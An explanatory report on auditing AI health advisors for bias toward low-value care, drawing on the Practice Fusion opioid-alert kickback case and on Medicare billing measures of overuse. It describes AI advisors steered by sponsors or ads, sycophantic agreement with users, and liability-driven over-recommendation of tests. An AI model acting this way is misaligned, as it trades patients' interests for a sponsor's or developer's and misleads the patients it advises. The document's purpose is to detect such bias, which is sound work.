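# Using low-value care measures to detect AI advisors biased towards unnecessary services

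## What biased advice towards more care is, and what a test must show

An AI advisor is a system, usually running on a large language model, that tells patients or clinicians what tests, treatments or visits to consider. Such a system can recommend more care than a case warrants, and sometimes a person or company other than the patient profits from the extra care. Health services researchers, who study how people obtain medical care and what it does for them, have measured the same problem in doctors for decades, so their methods are the obvious place to look for a test.

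Suppose a patient whose lower back has hurt for two weeks asks an AI advisor whether she should have a scan. She has no fever, history of cancer, leg weakness or bladder trouble. Doctors call signs like these red flags because they can point to an infection, a tumour or a compressed nerve. The advisor replies that most back pain eases within weeks, and adds that she could consider an MRI. Nobody can prove that answer wrong, because some competent doctors would order the scan and, on rare occasions, it would find something. An auditor who sees only this reply cannot tell whether the advisor would still have suggested an MRI if nobody earned money from MRIs.

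The scan is a clear example of low-value care, meaning services whose expected benefit to a given patient is nil or too small to justify their harm or cost. Bock, Vaassen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding healthcare efficiency*, a review of the field's vocabulary, illustrate the term with routine imaging for back pain without red flags. They define overuse a little more narrowly, as providing a service when its potential for harm exceeds its possible benefit, though many researchers use the two terms interchangeably. The harm from an MRI is mostly indirect, as when it reveals a bulging disc that would never have troubled the patient and the finding leads to injections or surgery. Bock and colleagues cite expert estimates that 10 to 30% of healthcare services could disappear without making patients worse off. Such a wide range is to be expected, because the estimate depends heavily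 on whose idea of benefit the researcher adopts.

Value also depends on the patient. The same MRI is appropriate for someone with back pain and a history of cancer. Appropriateness criteria are rules or expert ratings that identify the patients for whom a service's benefits outweigh its harms. They work well in clear cases but badly in grey-zone cases, where competent clinicians disagree about whether a service is warranted. An example is a patient with six weeks of back pain and some tingling down one leg.

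The patient also cannot tell afterwards whether she needed the MRI. Suppose she has the scan, it shows nothing alarming, and the pain fades in week five. She would have recovered anyway, but she cannot know that from her own experience. Economists call a service like this a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge whether it was necessary even after receiving it. Hu and Lei (2023), in *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets*, trace the idea to a 1973 paper by Darby and Karni and present it in a small model. A client has either a minor or a serious problem and does not know which. The minor treatment cures only the minor problem, while the serious treatment cures both. A client with a minor problem who buys the serious treatment is therefore cured, just like a client who needed it. The expert earns the price minus the cost, so he has a reason to recommend the serious treatment to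 everyone if its margin is larger.

This makes user satisfaction nearly worthless as a test of an advisor. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a Pew Research Center survey by Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), found that 95% of Americans who use chatbots for health find the information at least somewhat helpful. The health policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 69% of people who consult AI about health at least monthly feel confident that they can tell true information from false. Patients who had received a needless scan could give the same answers.

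Supplier-induced demand is economists' term for use of services that exists because a seller who also advises the buyer shifted the buyer's choice for the seller's own gain. The classic example is a doctor who owns the scanner. An AI advisor seldom owns the equipment, so the gain has to come from something else, such as an advertising contract, a referral fee or a hospital's licence for the software. Hu and Lei briefly mention a similar arrangement, in which a diagnostic clinic could distort its results to benefit drug vendors. Overuse steering, as the term is used here, is the AI version: a systematic tilt in an advisor's recommendations towards more services than the case warrants, to the benefit of someone other than the patient.

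### Five causes of the same advice

Suppose an advisor suggests an MRI to three in ten patients like this one, when guidelines support it for almost none. Steering is one of at least five possible explanations for the difference.

**Clinical error.** The model may recommend needless care because it gets the medicine wrong, but a model that is bad at medicine should also miss needed care. Ranji's *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage* describes a 2026 test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, under-triaged more than half of the emergencies, advising care within 24 to 48 hours when the patient should have gone in at once. In a second study that Ranji reviews, a model's advice was accurate when it worked alone and much less accurate when members of the public described the symptoms. If a model recommends too much care and does not also miss needed care, that counts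 somewhat against clinical error as the explanation.

**Defensive caution.** A developer can expect blame for a missed tumour but very little for an unnecessary scan. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of a chatbot that patients in China used before hospital visits. The chatbot recommended diagnostic tests without any caveat 94.5% of the time, yet attached warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics. The paper attributes this difference to legal liability, because a bad drug recommendation exposes the developer to it, whereas patients and the health system pay for an unneeded test. It also notes that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models include protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as an objective. The logs are consistent with this explanation but cannot prove it.

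Caution is hard to distinguish from steering because it can also benefit the developer, by helping it avoid lawsuits. In practice, caution should push towards tests in general, whoever sells them, while steering should push hardest towards the services that make money.

A chatbot may recommend an unnecessary service because the user asked for it. For example, a patient may write that an MRI found her neighbour's slipped disc and that she wants an MRI too. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. An auditor can check for this by rewording the request while keeping the symptoms the same.

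**Habits learned from doctors.** Language models learn from text by doctors and text about medical practice. If a tenth or more of that practice is waste, a model that reproduces it faithfully will reproduce the waste. Some of these habits may have developed because hospitals earned a fee for each scan. If so, that financial incentive still affects the model's advice, even though the model's maker earns nothing from the scans.

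A company can bias a model's advice for commercial gain through its training data, the standing instructions an operator gives it, or promotional material in its input. Promotional material can change which drug a model chooses. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 physician-written cases, in which a labelled drug advertisement raised the share of responses choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. A shift from one drug to its competitor is commercial bias but not overuse, so an audit of overuse has to look for shifts from no service to some service.

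### The quantity an audit wants

To separate steering from the rest, an auditor needs a comparison. The reference advisor is the neutral comparator, such as an earlier version of the same system or a model without a sponsor. For a patient *x* and a service *s*, the quantity of interest is

Δ(x) = P(advisor recommends s, given x) − P(reference advisor recommends s, given x)

averaged over a set of patients that the auditor chose in advance. The patient is the same on both sides, down to the wording of the message.

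The bias is a difference in probabilities because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. An auditor can write up the back-pain case as a test patient, meaning a real actor or written case with a known need, and present it to the advisor and the reference advisor 200 times each, in fresh conversations. The same doctor can't be tested this way, because they would remember the patient. If the advisor suggests an MRI in 62 conversations (31%) and the reference advisor in 44 (22%), the difference is 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 17.6. With 1,000 conversations each and the same shares, the interval narrows to roughly 5 to 13.

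The auditor must also decide beforehand whether "you could consider an MRI" counts as a recommendation. If a sponsor's influence turns "you don't need a scan" into "you could consider one", an auditor who counts only firm recommendations will miss the whole effect.

The contrast Δ is easy to confuse with the level of overuse, which is the share of an advisor's recommendations that are for low-value care. An advisor that suggests a needless MRI to 40% of patients is wasteful, but it shows no tilt if the reference advisor also does so for 40%. An advisor that suggests one to 6% of patients, against 2% for the reference advisor, may recommend less low-value care than most doctors and still have a tilt that deserves an explanation. A health system worried about waste therefore needs to know the level, while someone who suspects a hidden sponsor needs to know the contrast.

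How much the contrast reveals depends on the reference advisor. If it is the same model without the sponsor's material, then clinical error, learned habits, caution and compliance with the user are roughly equal on both sides and mostly cancel out. A rival company's model may differ in all of them. An earlier version falls somewhere in between. If the developer's lawyers have demanded more warnings since then, Δ can be positive without any commercial steering. An honest advisor that has become more careful is the most worrying false positive. If the earlier version already had the same sponsor, Δ can be zero and the auditor can miss the steering. A positive Δ may also be an improvement, if the reference advisor was sending people home who needed care. The auditor therefore has to show separately that the additional services were low-value.

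How often a system recommends a service cannot prove that anyone intended the bias. Proof of intent comes from contracts, payments, internal messages and the system's instructions, the kind of evidence that matters in a kickback case such as that of Practice Fusion, whose software prompted opioid prescriptions in exchange for payment. Someone could also pay for a bias and not get it, in which case there would be a contract but no difference in recommendations.

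### One hundred scans

An auditor who writes her own test patients knows what care they need. For real patients, she has to infer the need, often from claims data, which are billing records that list diagnoses, procedures and payments but little clinical detail. A claim may list "low back pain" and "MRI" but omit the leg weakness that justified the scan. Any measure based on these records will make mistakes. Suppose an advisor recommended 100 scans that patients then had, and 30 of them were truly unnecessary.

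| | Flagged as low-value | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unnecessary | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Justified | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly unnecessary services that the measure flags, here 24 of 30, or 80%. Specificity is the share of justified services that it leaves unflagged, here 56 of 70, also 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged services that are truly unnecessary, here 24 of 38, or 63%. So although the measure classifies 80% of each kind of scan correctly, more than a third of the scans it flags are justified, and its estimate of overuse is 38% when the true rate is 30%.

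Suppose a second advisor would give any patient the same advice as the first, but its users are sicker. More of them have a history of cancer or a recent fall, so only 10 of its 100 scans are unnecessary. The same measure flags 8 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 justified scans, 26 in all. The first advisor looks worse by 12 points, entirely because of case mix, the differences in how sick or complex the two advisors' patients are. The positive predictive value also falls to 31% for the second advisor, although the measure is the same.

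Differential error, which is measurement error that is larger for one advisor than for another, causes a similar problem. Suppose a second advisor sees the same patients as the first and recommends the same 30 unnecessary scans, but drafts a plausible justification for the medical record each time. If the measure catches only 15 of the 30, total flags drop from 38 to 29, and the second advisor appears to give better advice. A company that wanted to hide a bias would have a strong reason to improve these justifications.

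### Who asks, and who could profit

KFF found that 29% of US adults were using AI for health information at least monthly in May 2026, up from 17% in June 2024. Kikuchi and colleagues asked in June about any use at all and found 34%. A quarter of adults had tried to find out what was causing their symptoms, 22% had looked for information about treatments, and 15% had used a chatbot to help decide whether to see a doctor. More than half of recent users turn to AI before or after a medical visit, according to West Health (2026), which surveyed Americans with Gallup in late 2025. This complicates any audit of real patients, because both a doctor and an AI may have influenced the decision to get a scan. About 230 million people worldwide discuss their health with ChatGPT each week, according to an OpenAI figure cited by Chen and colleagues.

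Hospitals that earn a fee for each service have the clearest interest in biasing advice towards more care, and they can now buy ads next to the answers. Under OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), approved US hospitals, urgent care centres and sellers of medical tests may advertise in ChatGPT case by case, though not in conversations about a user's sensitive health condition. Health insurers may advertise too, and they often gain when patients use less care, so advertisers do not necessarily benefit from advice towards more. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, from October 2026, reports more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100,000 advertisers to date. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* describes a sample in which ads appeared on 28.69% of commercial healthcare prompts in July. The sample came from a firm that sells ad tracking, and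 it covered shopping-type queries rather than patients describing their symptoms.

Pennic (2026) reports in *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems* that the marketing firm WebMD Ignite began running ChatGPT campaigns for health systems in November, including a cardiology campaign for an academic medical centre. According to Pennic, OpenAI's policy is to label the ads, keep them visually separate and not let them influence the answers. If OpenAI follows this policy, the ads are ordinary marketing and Δ should be zero, which an outsider could check.

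Drug and device makers already pay to reach doctors in the same way. OpenEvidence, an AI system that answers clinical questions, is free to physicians and makes money by selling ads to pharmaceutical companies (MedCity News, 2026). Over 40% of US physicians use it, and it shows them short video ads based on what they search for, according to eWeek's *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’ Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation*. Selling ads is not evidence that the answers are biased. But if a tool like this were biased, its advice would reach the patient as her own doctor's order, which would look like any other order in the billing record.

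## Practice Fusion: software paid to prompt opioid prescriptions

Between 2016 and 2019, advice that a drug maker had paid for reached American patients as their own doctors' orders. The advice came through Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that gave independent doctors free software for keeping patient records. About 30,000 practices have used the software, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020). Advertising paid for the service, and drug makers also paid the company to create clinical decision support alerts, which appear while a doctor has a patient's record open and suggest a test, a form or a treatment.

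Two U.S. Department of Justice court documents from January 2020 contain most of the evidence. Practice Fusion signed the *Statement of Facts* (2020) and admitted what is in it. Prosecutors alone wrote the *Information* (2020), the formal charge, which makes some further allegations. Both documents call the payer "Pharma Co. X". A later department release, *Former Practice Fusion Sales Executive Pleads Guilty To Obstructing Government Investigations*, identifies it as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. Purdue pleaded guilty in November 2020 to conspiring with Practice Fusion.

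### How marketing staff shaped the alert

Purdue and Practice Fusion began talking in 2013. Early on, they considered a tool to help doctors screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but dropped the idea. By March 2015, Purdue had noticed that doctors were prescribing lower doses of its leading product, an extended-release opioid, which releases its dose over many hours. Practice Fusion offered an alert targeting patients who had never taken opioids and those on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous but earned Purdue less.

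A Practice Fusion employee forecast that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 additional patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in revenue. The company knew that it could not lawfully sell alerts on their expected returns, and the employee emailed colleagues, "Don't include the ROI [return on investment] in the proposal." They would explain it to the client in person instead. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Purdue's own marketers forecast that 22,500 patients would switch to extended-release opioids and that Purdue would earn back twice what it spent. They later cut the forecast return to 1.31 times the spending.

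Purdue agreed to pay $815,100 for the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past patient records, $959,700 in all. It split the cost equally among the marketing budgets of its three extended-release brands.

Marketing staff then edited the alert. In January 2016 Purdue's director of e-marketing, who was not a physician, asked for a box that doctors could tick to record "Extended Release Opioid initiated", hoping it would make them reconsider the patient's therapy. In April Purdue's staff chose a list of pain treatments from a medical journal article about opioid abuse, and one of them proposed in an email using the list "plus opioids?". A physician at each company approved the edited alert.

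Both companies promised in the contract to follow national guidelines and not to encourage the use of Purdue's products, which would have reassured an auditor who read nothing else. The emails and meeting notes contradict those promises. In its notes on the first design call, Practice Fusion defined success as more prescriptions for Purdue's drugs, with the word "appropriately" in capitals.

### What the doctor saw

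The alert went live in July 2016. It prompted doctors to record a pain score from zero to ten, and suggested a longer pain questionnaire for patients who had scored four or more at least twice in three months or had a diagnosis of chronic pain. If the pain persisted or the doctor completed the questionnaire, a further prompt asked the doctor for a follow-up plan and offered an alphabetical drop-down menu of ten entries. "Opioid Therapy", with short-acting and extended-release forms in brackets, was seventh, after physical and behavioural therapy and before "Pain resolved".

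The menu contained no brand names, so searching the alert for OxyContin would have found nothing. Purdue did not need a brand name there. It had told Practice Fusion that it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids and could expect most of any growth.

The menu conflicted with the guideline that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had published that March. The CDC advised doctors to prefer other treatments for chronic pain and to start with immediate-release drugs if they used opioids. It said to reserve extended-release opioids for patients with severe, continuous pain who had already taken immediate-release opioids daily for at least a week. The menu listed extended-release opioids as an option equal to exercise or ordinary painkillers, even for patients with moderate pain who had never taken an opioid. Staff at both companies had read the guideline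 while designing the alert.

### What it did to prescribing

In a December 2016 presentation to Purdue, Practice Fusion reported that the alert had appeared during 21 million visits and reached 97,000 healthcare providers, and that there had been a "general shift" from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. The presentation also showed that pain had fallen in only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids, the lowest share of any treatment compared. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting considered pausing the programme, but it ran until spring 2019, by which time the alert had fired more than 230 million times. That count apparently includes the prompts for pain scores and questionnaires, so doctors would have seen the opioid menu less often.

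The number of additional prescriptions is less certain. Practice Fusion admitted that providers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. The U.S. Department of Justice also charged that the alerts resulted in tens of thousands of additional prescriptions, but its *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), under which prosecutors suspended the charges, expressly excludes that estimate from the company's admissions. *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions*, a scholarly account of the settlement, nevertheless repeats the estimate as fact.

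The estimate is weakly supported because it relies on the higher prescribing rate among providers who received the alerts. Two of the three alerts appeared only for patients in pain, so a doctor who saw many alerts probably had more of these patients and would have prescribed more opioids anyway. The court papers describe no adjustment for this. A Purdue marketing document from October 2016 mentions a control group of providers, but the court papers don't describe how the companies chose it. The estimate may be right, but the published record doesn't include enough information to check it.

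Even if the alerts led to 50,000 additional prescriptions, the effect per alert was tiny, at one prescription for every 4,600 alerts. Practice Fusion's own forecast works out to one new patient for every 35 providers the alert reached in its first five months. No single doctor would notice a change that small. A dermatologist near Atlanta who had used the software for five years told the Los Angeles Times that she did not recall seeing such an alert.

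In a poster at a public symposium, the companies later reported that the share of care plans that included opioid therapy had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. However, doctors who received the alert were also writing thousands more care plans each month. If the total number of plans rose by more than about 64%, the number that included opioids went up even though the share fell. A sponsor can therefore make a bias look like an improvement by choosing what to measure. The poster also did not analyse actual opioid prescriptions, and it left out Purdue's commercial purpose.

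### The settlement and the kickback law

Practice Fusion agreed in January 2020 to pay $145 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The total included a criminal fine of $25.4 million, forfeiture of the $959,700 it received from Purdue, and $118.6 million in civil settlements. The civil settlements also covered alerts sponsored under thirteen other deals and allegations that Practice Fusion had misrepresented its software's features to get it certified. The company admitted only the opioid scheme.

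Prosecutors deferred the criminal charges for three years, on condition that an independent oversight organisation approve any new sponsored alert. They later alleged that Practice Fusion had failed to replace that organisation after it resigned. The company denied any breach but agreed to pay $200,000 and extend the deferral by eleven weeks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*.

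The charges rested on the Anti-Kickback Statute, a federal law that forbids anyone to knowingly and wilfully take payment for recommending, or arranging for, the purchase of something that a federal health programme may pay for. This was the first criminal case against a vendor of electronic health records. Prosecutors treated the alert as the recommendation and Practice Fusion as the one making it. On this reading, taking the payment is a crime even if no prescriptions result. Practice Fusion could therefore agree that the facts proved the charges beyond a reasonable doubt without admitting that the alert had led to tens of thousands of prescriptions. In the civil case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* also alleges that kickbacks tainted the resulting prescriptions, and that the bills for them to Medicare and other federal programmes were therefore false claims.

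Drug makers could legally pay for alerts that followed established medical guidelines, according to the Vermont newspaper Seven Days. In 2014 a Practice Fusion employee warned a colleague that sponsored influence on clinical decisions "has legal implications", unlike a banner advertisement. By inference, a chatbot company could face the same distinction between selling a labelled ad beside an answer and selling a change to the answer, at least where a federal programme pays for the recommended service.

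### How investigators found it

The investigation of Practice Fusion grew out of a lawsuit over a missed brain scan. In late 2012 a Vermont doctor ordered the scan for a woman with severe headaches, but it was never done, and she died of a brain haemorrhage a few months later. According to Seven Days, her husband sued, and the federal lawyer who defended the clinic began to suspect that its records software had lost the order. He found a long list of complaints about the vendor, eClinicalWorks, which settled with his office for $155 million in 2017. The office then looked for similar problems at other vendors, and one of those civil inquiries led to the criminal case against Practice Fusion.

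Miliard's *Allscripts subsidiary Practice Fusion served with grand jury subpoena* reports that prosecutors first asked Practice Fusion for documents in March 2017, eight months after the alert went live, and that a grand jury subpoena followed two years later. In the meantime, the company told prosecutors several times that it had found nothing troubling, and they moved part of the investigation undercover. A sales executive deleted hundreds of relevant files from his laptop and later pleaded guilty to attempted obstruction. If others had also deleted files, prosecutors might have had little evidence to prove intent.

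No prescribing statistic appears in any of these accounts as the reason for the investigation. Prosecutors later used prescribing rates to describe the harm. This suggests that measures of utilisation played no part in the discovery, although prosecutors have not published every step they took. The dates support this inference, because Medicare had not yet published its prescribing figures for 2016 when the inquiry began.

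### Whether routine checks would have caught it

Comparing the menu with guidelines could have flagged the software soonest. In July 2016 anyone with access to the software could have put the menu beside the CDC guideline and listed the differences. The court papers document those differences, but it is an inference that an outside reviewer would have noticed them. The reviewer would still have had no evidence of payment. A Medicare quality measure already called on doctors to write a follow-up plan for patients in pain, so an honest vendor could have built a similar menu in response, and the same comparison would have flagged that vendor too.

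Any account of what a claims measure would have shown is inference. An analyst could have used billing records to count patients who started an extended-release opioid with no recent prescription for an immediate-release one. The analyst would probably have found many, both before and after July 2016, whatever records software their doctors used. Bills do not include pain scores or show which alert was on the screen. The count would have revealed, in 2017 at the earliest, a good deal of questionable prescribing but no link to Practice Fusion.

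Practice Fusion compared prescribing before and after the alert, and the shift it reported in December 2016 is on record. An outsider would have found it harder to detect the shift this way, because doctors were already becoming warier of opioids. Suppose 1,000 doctors using Practice Fusion wrote 5,000 extended-release prescriptions in the year before the alert and 4,800 in the year after. If 1,000 similar doctors with other software went from 5,000 to 4,500, the Practice Fusion group wrote 300 more than expected, even though its total fell.

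The data for that comparison existed. Medicare publishes yearly prescription counts for individual doctors, and federal incentive records show which software many of them used. *Electronic Health Record Legal Settlements in the US*, a review of settlements with six vendors, used such records to count the clinicians on each product. Because Medicare publishes its data late, the comparison would probably have produced a result in 2018, perhaps a year before the alert was removed. That date is an inference, and it assumes someone would have thought to sort doctors by software. A positive result could also have had an innocent cause, such as pain clinics switching to Practice Fusion because it was free.

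### A fixed menu and a variable answer

Every doctor who opened the follow-up menu saw the same ten entries, so an inspector could have read all of the advice in a minute. She would still have needed statistics to measure how the menu affected prescribing.

A conversational AI has no such menu, and a bias in its advice shows only in how often it mentions something across many answers. Suppose a sponsored version mentions an extended-release opioid in 3% of conversations and an unsponsored version does so in 2%. An auditor would need about 3,800 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An inspector who obtained the model's standing instructions could read any bias the company had written into them, but a bias introduced through the training data may not be written down anywhere.

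## Medicare claims measures of low-value care

Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, traditionally pays doctors and hospitals a fee for each service, so every scan or operation produces a bill, whoever or whatever suggested it. Schwartz, Landon and Elshaug (2014) wrote 26 rules for identifying bills for care the patient probably did not need, and other researchers have since reused and adapted them. These rules are an obvious place to start when studying an AI advisor's influence on real patients, because the billing data already exist.

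### From guideline to billing rule

Schwartz and colleagues started from published lists of services that doctors should avoid. The best known come from Choosing Wisely, a campaign in which more than 60 American medical societies each named five services of little value. The researchers kept a service only if bills contained enough detail to separate most needless uses from justified ones. They excluded scans for blood clots in the lungs, for example, because such a scan is justified when the doctor has good reason to suspect a clot, and bills don't record that reason. The evidence against each service also had to predate 2009, the year of the bills, because doctors could not have followed research that did not yet exist.

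*Measuring Health Care Quality and Value* (Schwartz, 2015), a doctoral dissertation that contains a version of the article, lists the codes for each rule. The rule for low back pain first finds bills with procedure codes for X-rays, CT scans or MRIs of the spine. The broad version of the measure counts the scan as low-value if the same bill also has a diagnosis code for low back pain.

The narrow version adds two conditions. First, the bill must not list any of 13 kinds of diagnosis that could justify a scan: cancer, injury, intravenous drug abuse, nerve damage, fever, weight loss, loss of appetite, night sweats, anaemia and four serious infections. Second, the scan must take place within six weeks of the first back-pain diagnosis, because most back pain improves in that time. In both versions, a repeat scan within seven days does not count.

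Both versions correctly flag an MRI for a patient whose back has hurt for two weeks and who has no red flags. Only the broad version would flag the scan if she had cancer and the bill listed it, or if her pain had started three months earlier. Both would flag a scan ordered for leg weakness if the bill left the weakness out.

A rate also depends on its denominator. Schwartz and colleagues divided by everyone in their Medicare sample, most of whom had no back pain, and found 12.4 low-value back scans per 100 people using the broad version of the measure and 4.5 using the narrow one. These figures measure how much of this care a population receives, but not how often doctors scan patients with back pain.

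*Choosing Wisely* (Colla, Morden and colleagues), a study of 11 low-value services across US regions, used the narrower denominator. It included Medicare patients with a new diagnosis of back pain and excluded anyone with back pain, injury or nerve damage in the previous 12 months, or with cancer at any point in the study. Of the remaining patients, 22.5% had a scan within six weeks, with regional rates from 12.8% to 32.9%. An auditor comparing two advisors needs a denominator like this, because otherwise the advisor with more back-pain patients would look more wasteful.

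### Broad and narrow results

Schwartz and colleagues applied both versions of every measure to the 2009 bills of 1,360,908 people. By the broad versions, 42% of them received at least one low-value service that year, and these services accounted for 2.7% of Medicare's spending on hospital and outpatient care. By the narrow versions, the figures were 25% and 0.6%. For all of traditional Medicare, these shares of spending amount to $8.5 billion and $1.9 billion.

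| Service | Broad version counts | Narrow version also requires | Broad, per 100 people | Narrow, per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back imaging | Any scan billed with low back pain | No warning diagnosis; within six weeks | 12.4 | 4.5 |
| Bowel cancer screening | Patients aged 75 and over | Age over 85; no past bowel cancer; screening codes only | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Heart stress test | Patients with known, stable heart disease | A past heart attack; no link to hospital or emergency care | 7.8 | 0.8 |
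| Cervical cancer screening | Women aged 65 and over | No past cancer or abnormal result | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| All 26 measures | | | 80 | 33 |

The choice between the narrow and broad versions matters little for cervical screening, where age determines most cases, but it changes the number of stress tests flagged almost tenfold. The true amount of overuse could fall outside the range between the two totals, because the narrow versions still flag some justified care and the broad ones cover only 26 services. The spending figures also exclude any follow-up care the services led to.

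Later counts are similar. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, reran the measures on all 2012 claims and found that 37% of people had received a low-value service on the broad versions and 21% on the narrow ones. These services accounted for 1.7% and 0.6% of spending, respectively. *Trends in Low-Value Health Service Use and Spending* (Mafi, Reid and colleagues, 2021) used commercial software with 32 measures and reported that the share of people receiving low-value services fell slowly, from 36.3% in 2014 to 33.6% in 2018.

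The total rates agree more closely than the rates for individual services. Mafi and colleagues counted 1.6 low-value back scans per 1,000 people in 2014. The rate under the narrow Schwartz measure was 45 per 1,000 five years earlier. Doctors did not stop scanning backs in those five years, so nearly all of the gap must come from differences in the measures' rules. An auditor therefore can't compare an advisor's rate on one set of measures with a rate from another set.

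Schwartz and colleagues also compared regions, after adjusting for patients' age, chronic illnesses and the wealth of their neighbourhoods. Low-value care cost $227 per person in the region at the 5th percentile and $416 in the region at the 95th. The $189 gap is smaller than the $227 spent in the lower-cost region. Comparing regions with each other would therefore miss more than half of the measured waste, because every region has it.

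### Combining services into one score

If the same habits or incentives cause different kinds of needless care, a few services that can be measured in claims could serve as a proxy for the many that can't. Schwartz and colleagues tested this by grouping their measures into six categories and checking whether regions that were high on one were also high on others. Five of the six were positively correlated, with coefficients from 0.14 to 0.54 and an average of 0.33. The sixth, which covered two operations on the spine and knee, did not follow this pattern.

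Regional differences in how doctors record diagnoses could explain part of these correlations, since they would shift many measures at once, but not all of it. Screening people who are too old for it and testing before minor surgery were also correlated, at 0.32, and those measures hardly depend on diagnosis codes.

Colla and colleagues combined the rates of their 11 services into a single score for each region. They expressed each rate as a number of standard deviations above or below the average across regions, then took the mean. Regions with higher total spending and more specialists per primary care doctor had higher scores. The score was unrelated to how often patients did not receive effective care, which suggests that low-value care is not just one aspect of poor care overall.

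The Johns Hopkins Overuse Index is a larger version of the same idea. Oakes, Chang and Segal (2019), in *Systemic overuse of health care in a commercially insured US population, 2010–2015*, describe it as a normalised measure of systemic overuse and adapted it from Medicare to private insurance. *Factors Associated With Overuse of Health Care Within US Health Systems* used an edition with 17 indicators to score 676 health systems. Scores ranged from −8.5 to 3.1, with the average set to zero. That edition added five indicators to earlier work and dropped eight, so scores from different editions are not directly comparable.

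A composite rests on the assumption that its parts have a common cause. That is reasonable when the cause is a region's medical culture, but doubtful when it is a sponsor, who would pay for more of one service. Suppose a sponsored advisor raised back imaging in one region by one standard deviation and changed nothing else. The Colla score would rise by one eleventh of that, or 0.09. The 11 services have a published Cronbach's alpha of 0.66, which implies an average correlation of about 0.15 and a standard deviation of about 0.48 for the score. A large effect on one service would thus move the composite by about a fifth of its standard deviation, too little for anyone to notice.

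Averaging also removes only errors that differ from service to service. A hospital that records every minor diagnosis will qualify for more exclusions on nearly every measure, and combining 17 measures won't cancel that out. The Overuse Index is centred on the average system, so a single AI tool that pushed all 676 systems equally towards more scans would leave every score unchanged.

### How often a flag is wrong

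Three published measures identify unnecessary back imaging: Schwartz, Colla, and HEDIS, which US health plans use in quality reports. *Agreement Among Measures Examining Low-Value Imaging for Low Back Pain* (2021) applied all three to the insurance claims of 1,835,620 adults under 65. The overall rates were similar, at 24.0%, 26.6% and 27.5%, but of the 404,611 patients flagged by at least one measure, only 56.3% were flagged by all three.

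The measures agreed almost perfectly on who had back pain and who had a scan, but they differed on which diagnoses justified a scan and so excluded a patient from the low-value count. Together they used 4,038 diagnosis codes for these exclusions, only half of which appeared in all three measures. The Schwartz measure excluded far more patients than the others, largely because its list included tiredness, fever, anaemia and nerve pain. Agreement was worst for MRI, the most expensive scan. The comparison also used the same time windows for all three measures, so the original versions would probably disagree more.

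Leaving out procedure codes can substantially change a measured rate. Colla, Morden and Sequist (2016) published an erratum after finding that they had omitted some codes from their cervical screening measure. Adding them raised the rate from 3.1% to 9.8%. The ranking of regions hardly changed, so the omission matters less when the measure is used only to compare regions.

To learn which flags are right, researchers have to read patients' charts, the full medical records that include the doctor's notes. *Evaluating Two Measures of Lumbar Spine MRI Overuse* (Avoundjian, Gidwani and colleagues, 2016) compared charts with Medicare's own measure, rather than the Schwartz one, for 146 lower-back MRIs at a veterans' hospital system in Palo Alto. The chart reviewers judged 59% of all the scans inappropriate, while the billing measure flagged only 23%. The researchers had expected the charts to show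 that many of the flagged scans were justified.

The published percentages imply that the measure correctly flagged about 23 of 86 inappropriate scans (27% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged about 11 of 60 appropriate ones (82% specificity), so roughly two-thirds of its flags were correct. Some of the disagreement may reflect different standards rather than missing information, because the reviewers and the billing measure used different criteria. The sample was also small and came from one place.

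Measures for other services are more accurate. *Maintaining automated measurement of Choosing Wisely adherence* (Angiolillo, Rosenbloom and colleagues, 2019) tested 11 automated measures at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and found a median sensitivity of 80% and a median specificity of 88%. Accuracy varies a good deal by service. In *Measuring Overuse With Electronic Health Records Data* (2018), reviewers at a large Massachusetts practice group read the charts of 200 flagged cases for each measure, looking for justifications that the coded data had missed. They found justifications for 3% of flagged bone density scans in women under 65, 22.5% of flagged sinus scans and antibiotic prescriptions for sinus infections, and 29% of flagged cervical smears after a hysterectomy.

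That study also shows how a needless test can justify the next one. Many women's charts noted mildly thin bones, which justified a repeat scan, but the note often came from an earlier scan that was not clearly needed. If an advisor recommended both scans, the second would count as justified. Some of the procedure rules have had no such check. *Adverse Events and Hospital-Acquired Conditions Associated With Potential Low-Value Care* acknowledges that nobody had compared its algorithms, two of which come from the Overuse Index, with a standard such as chart review.

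Suppose one advisor's patients have 1,000 scans, of which 15% are unnecessary, and an auditor checks them using a measure with similar error rates (a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%). The measure flags 90 of the 150 unnecessary scans and 85 of the 850 justified ones, so only about 51% of its 175 flags are right. If the auditor showed the advisor's developer a flagged scan as evidence of bias, that scan would be justified about half the time.

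The overall rate comes out much better, at 17.5% against a true 15%, because the 60 scans the measure missed nearly offset the 85 it wrongly flagged. That is luck. In general, if *p* is the true share of unnecessary scans, then

flagged share = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

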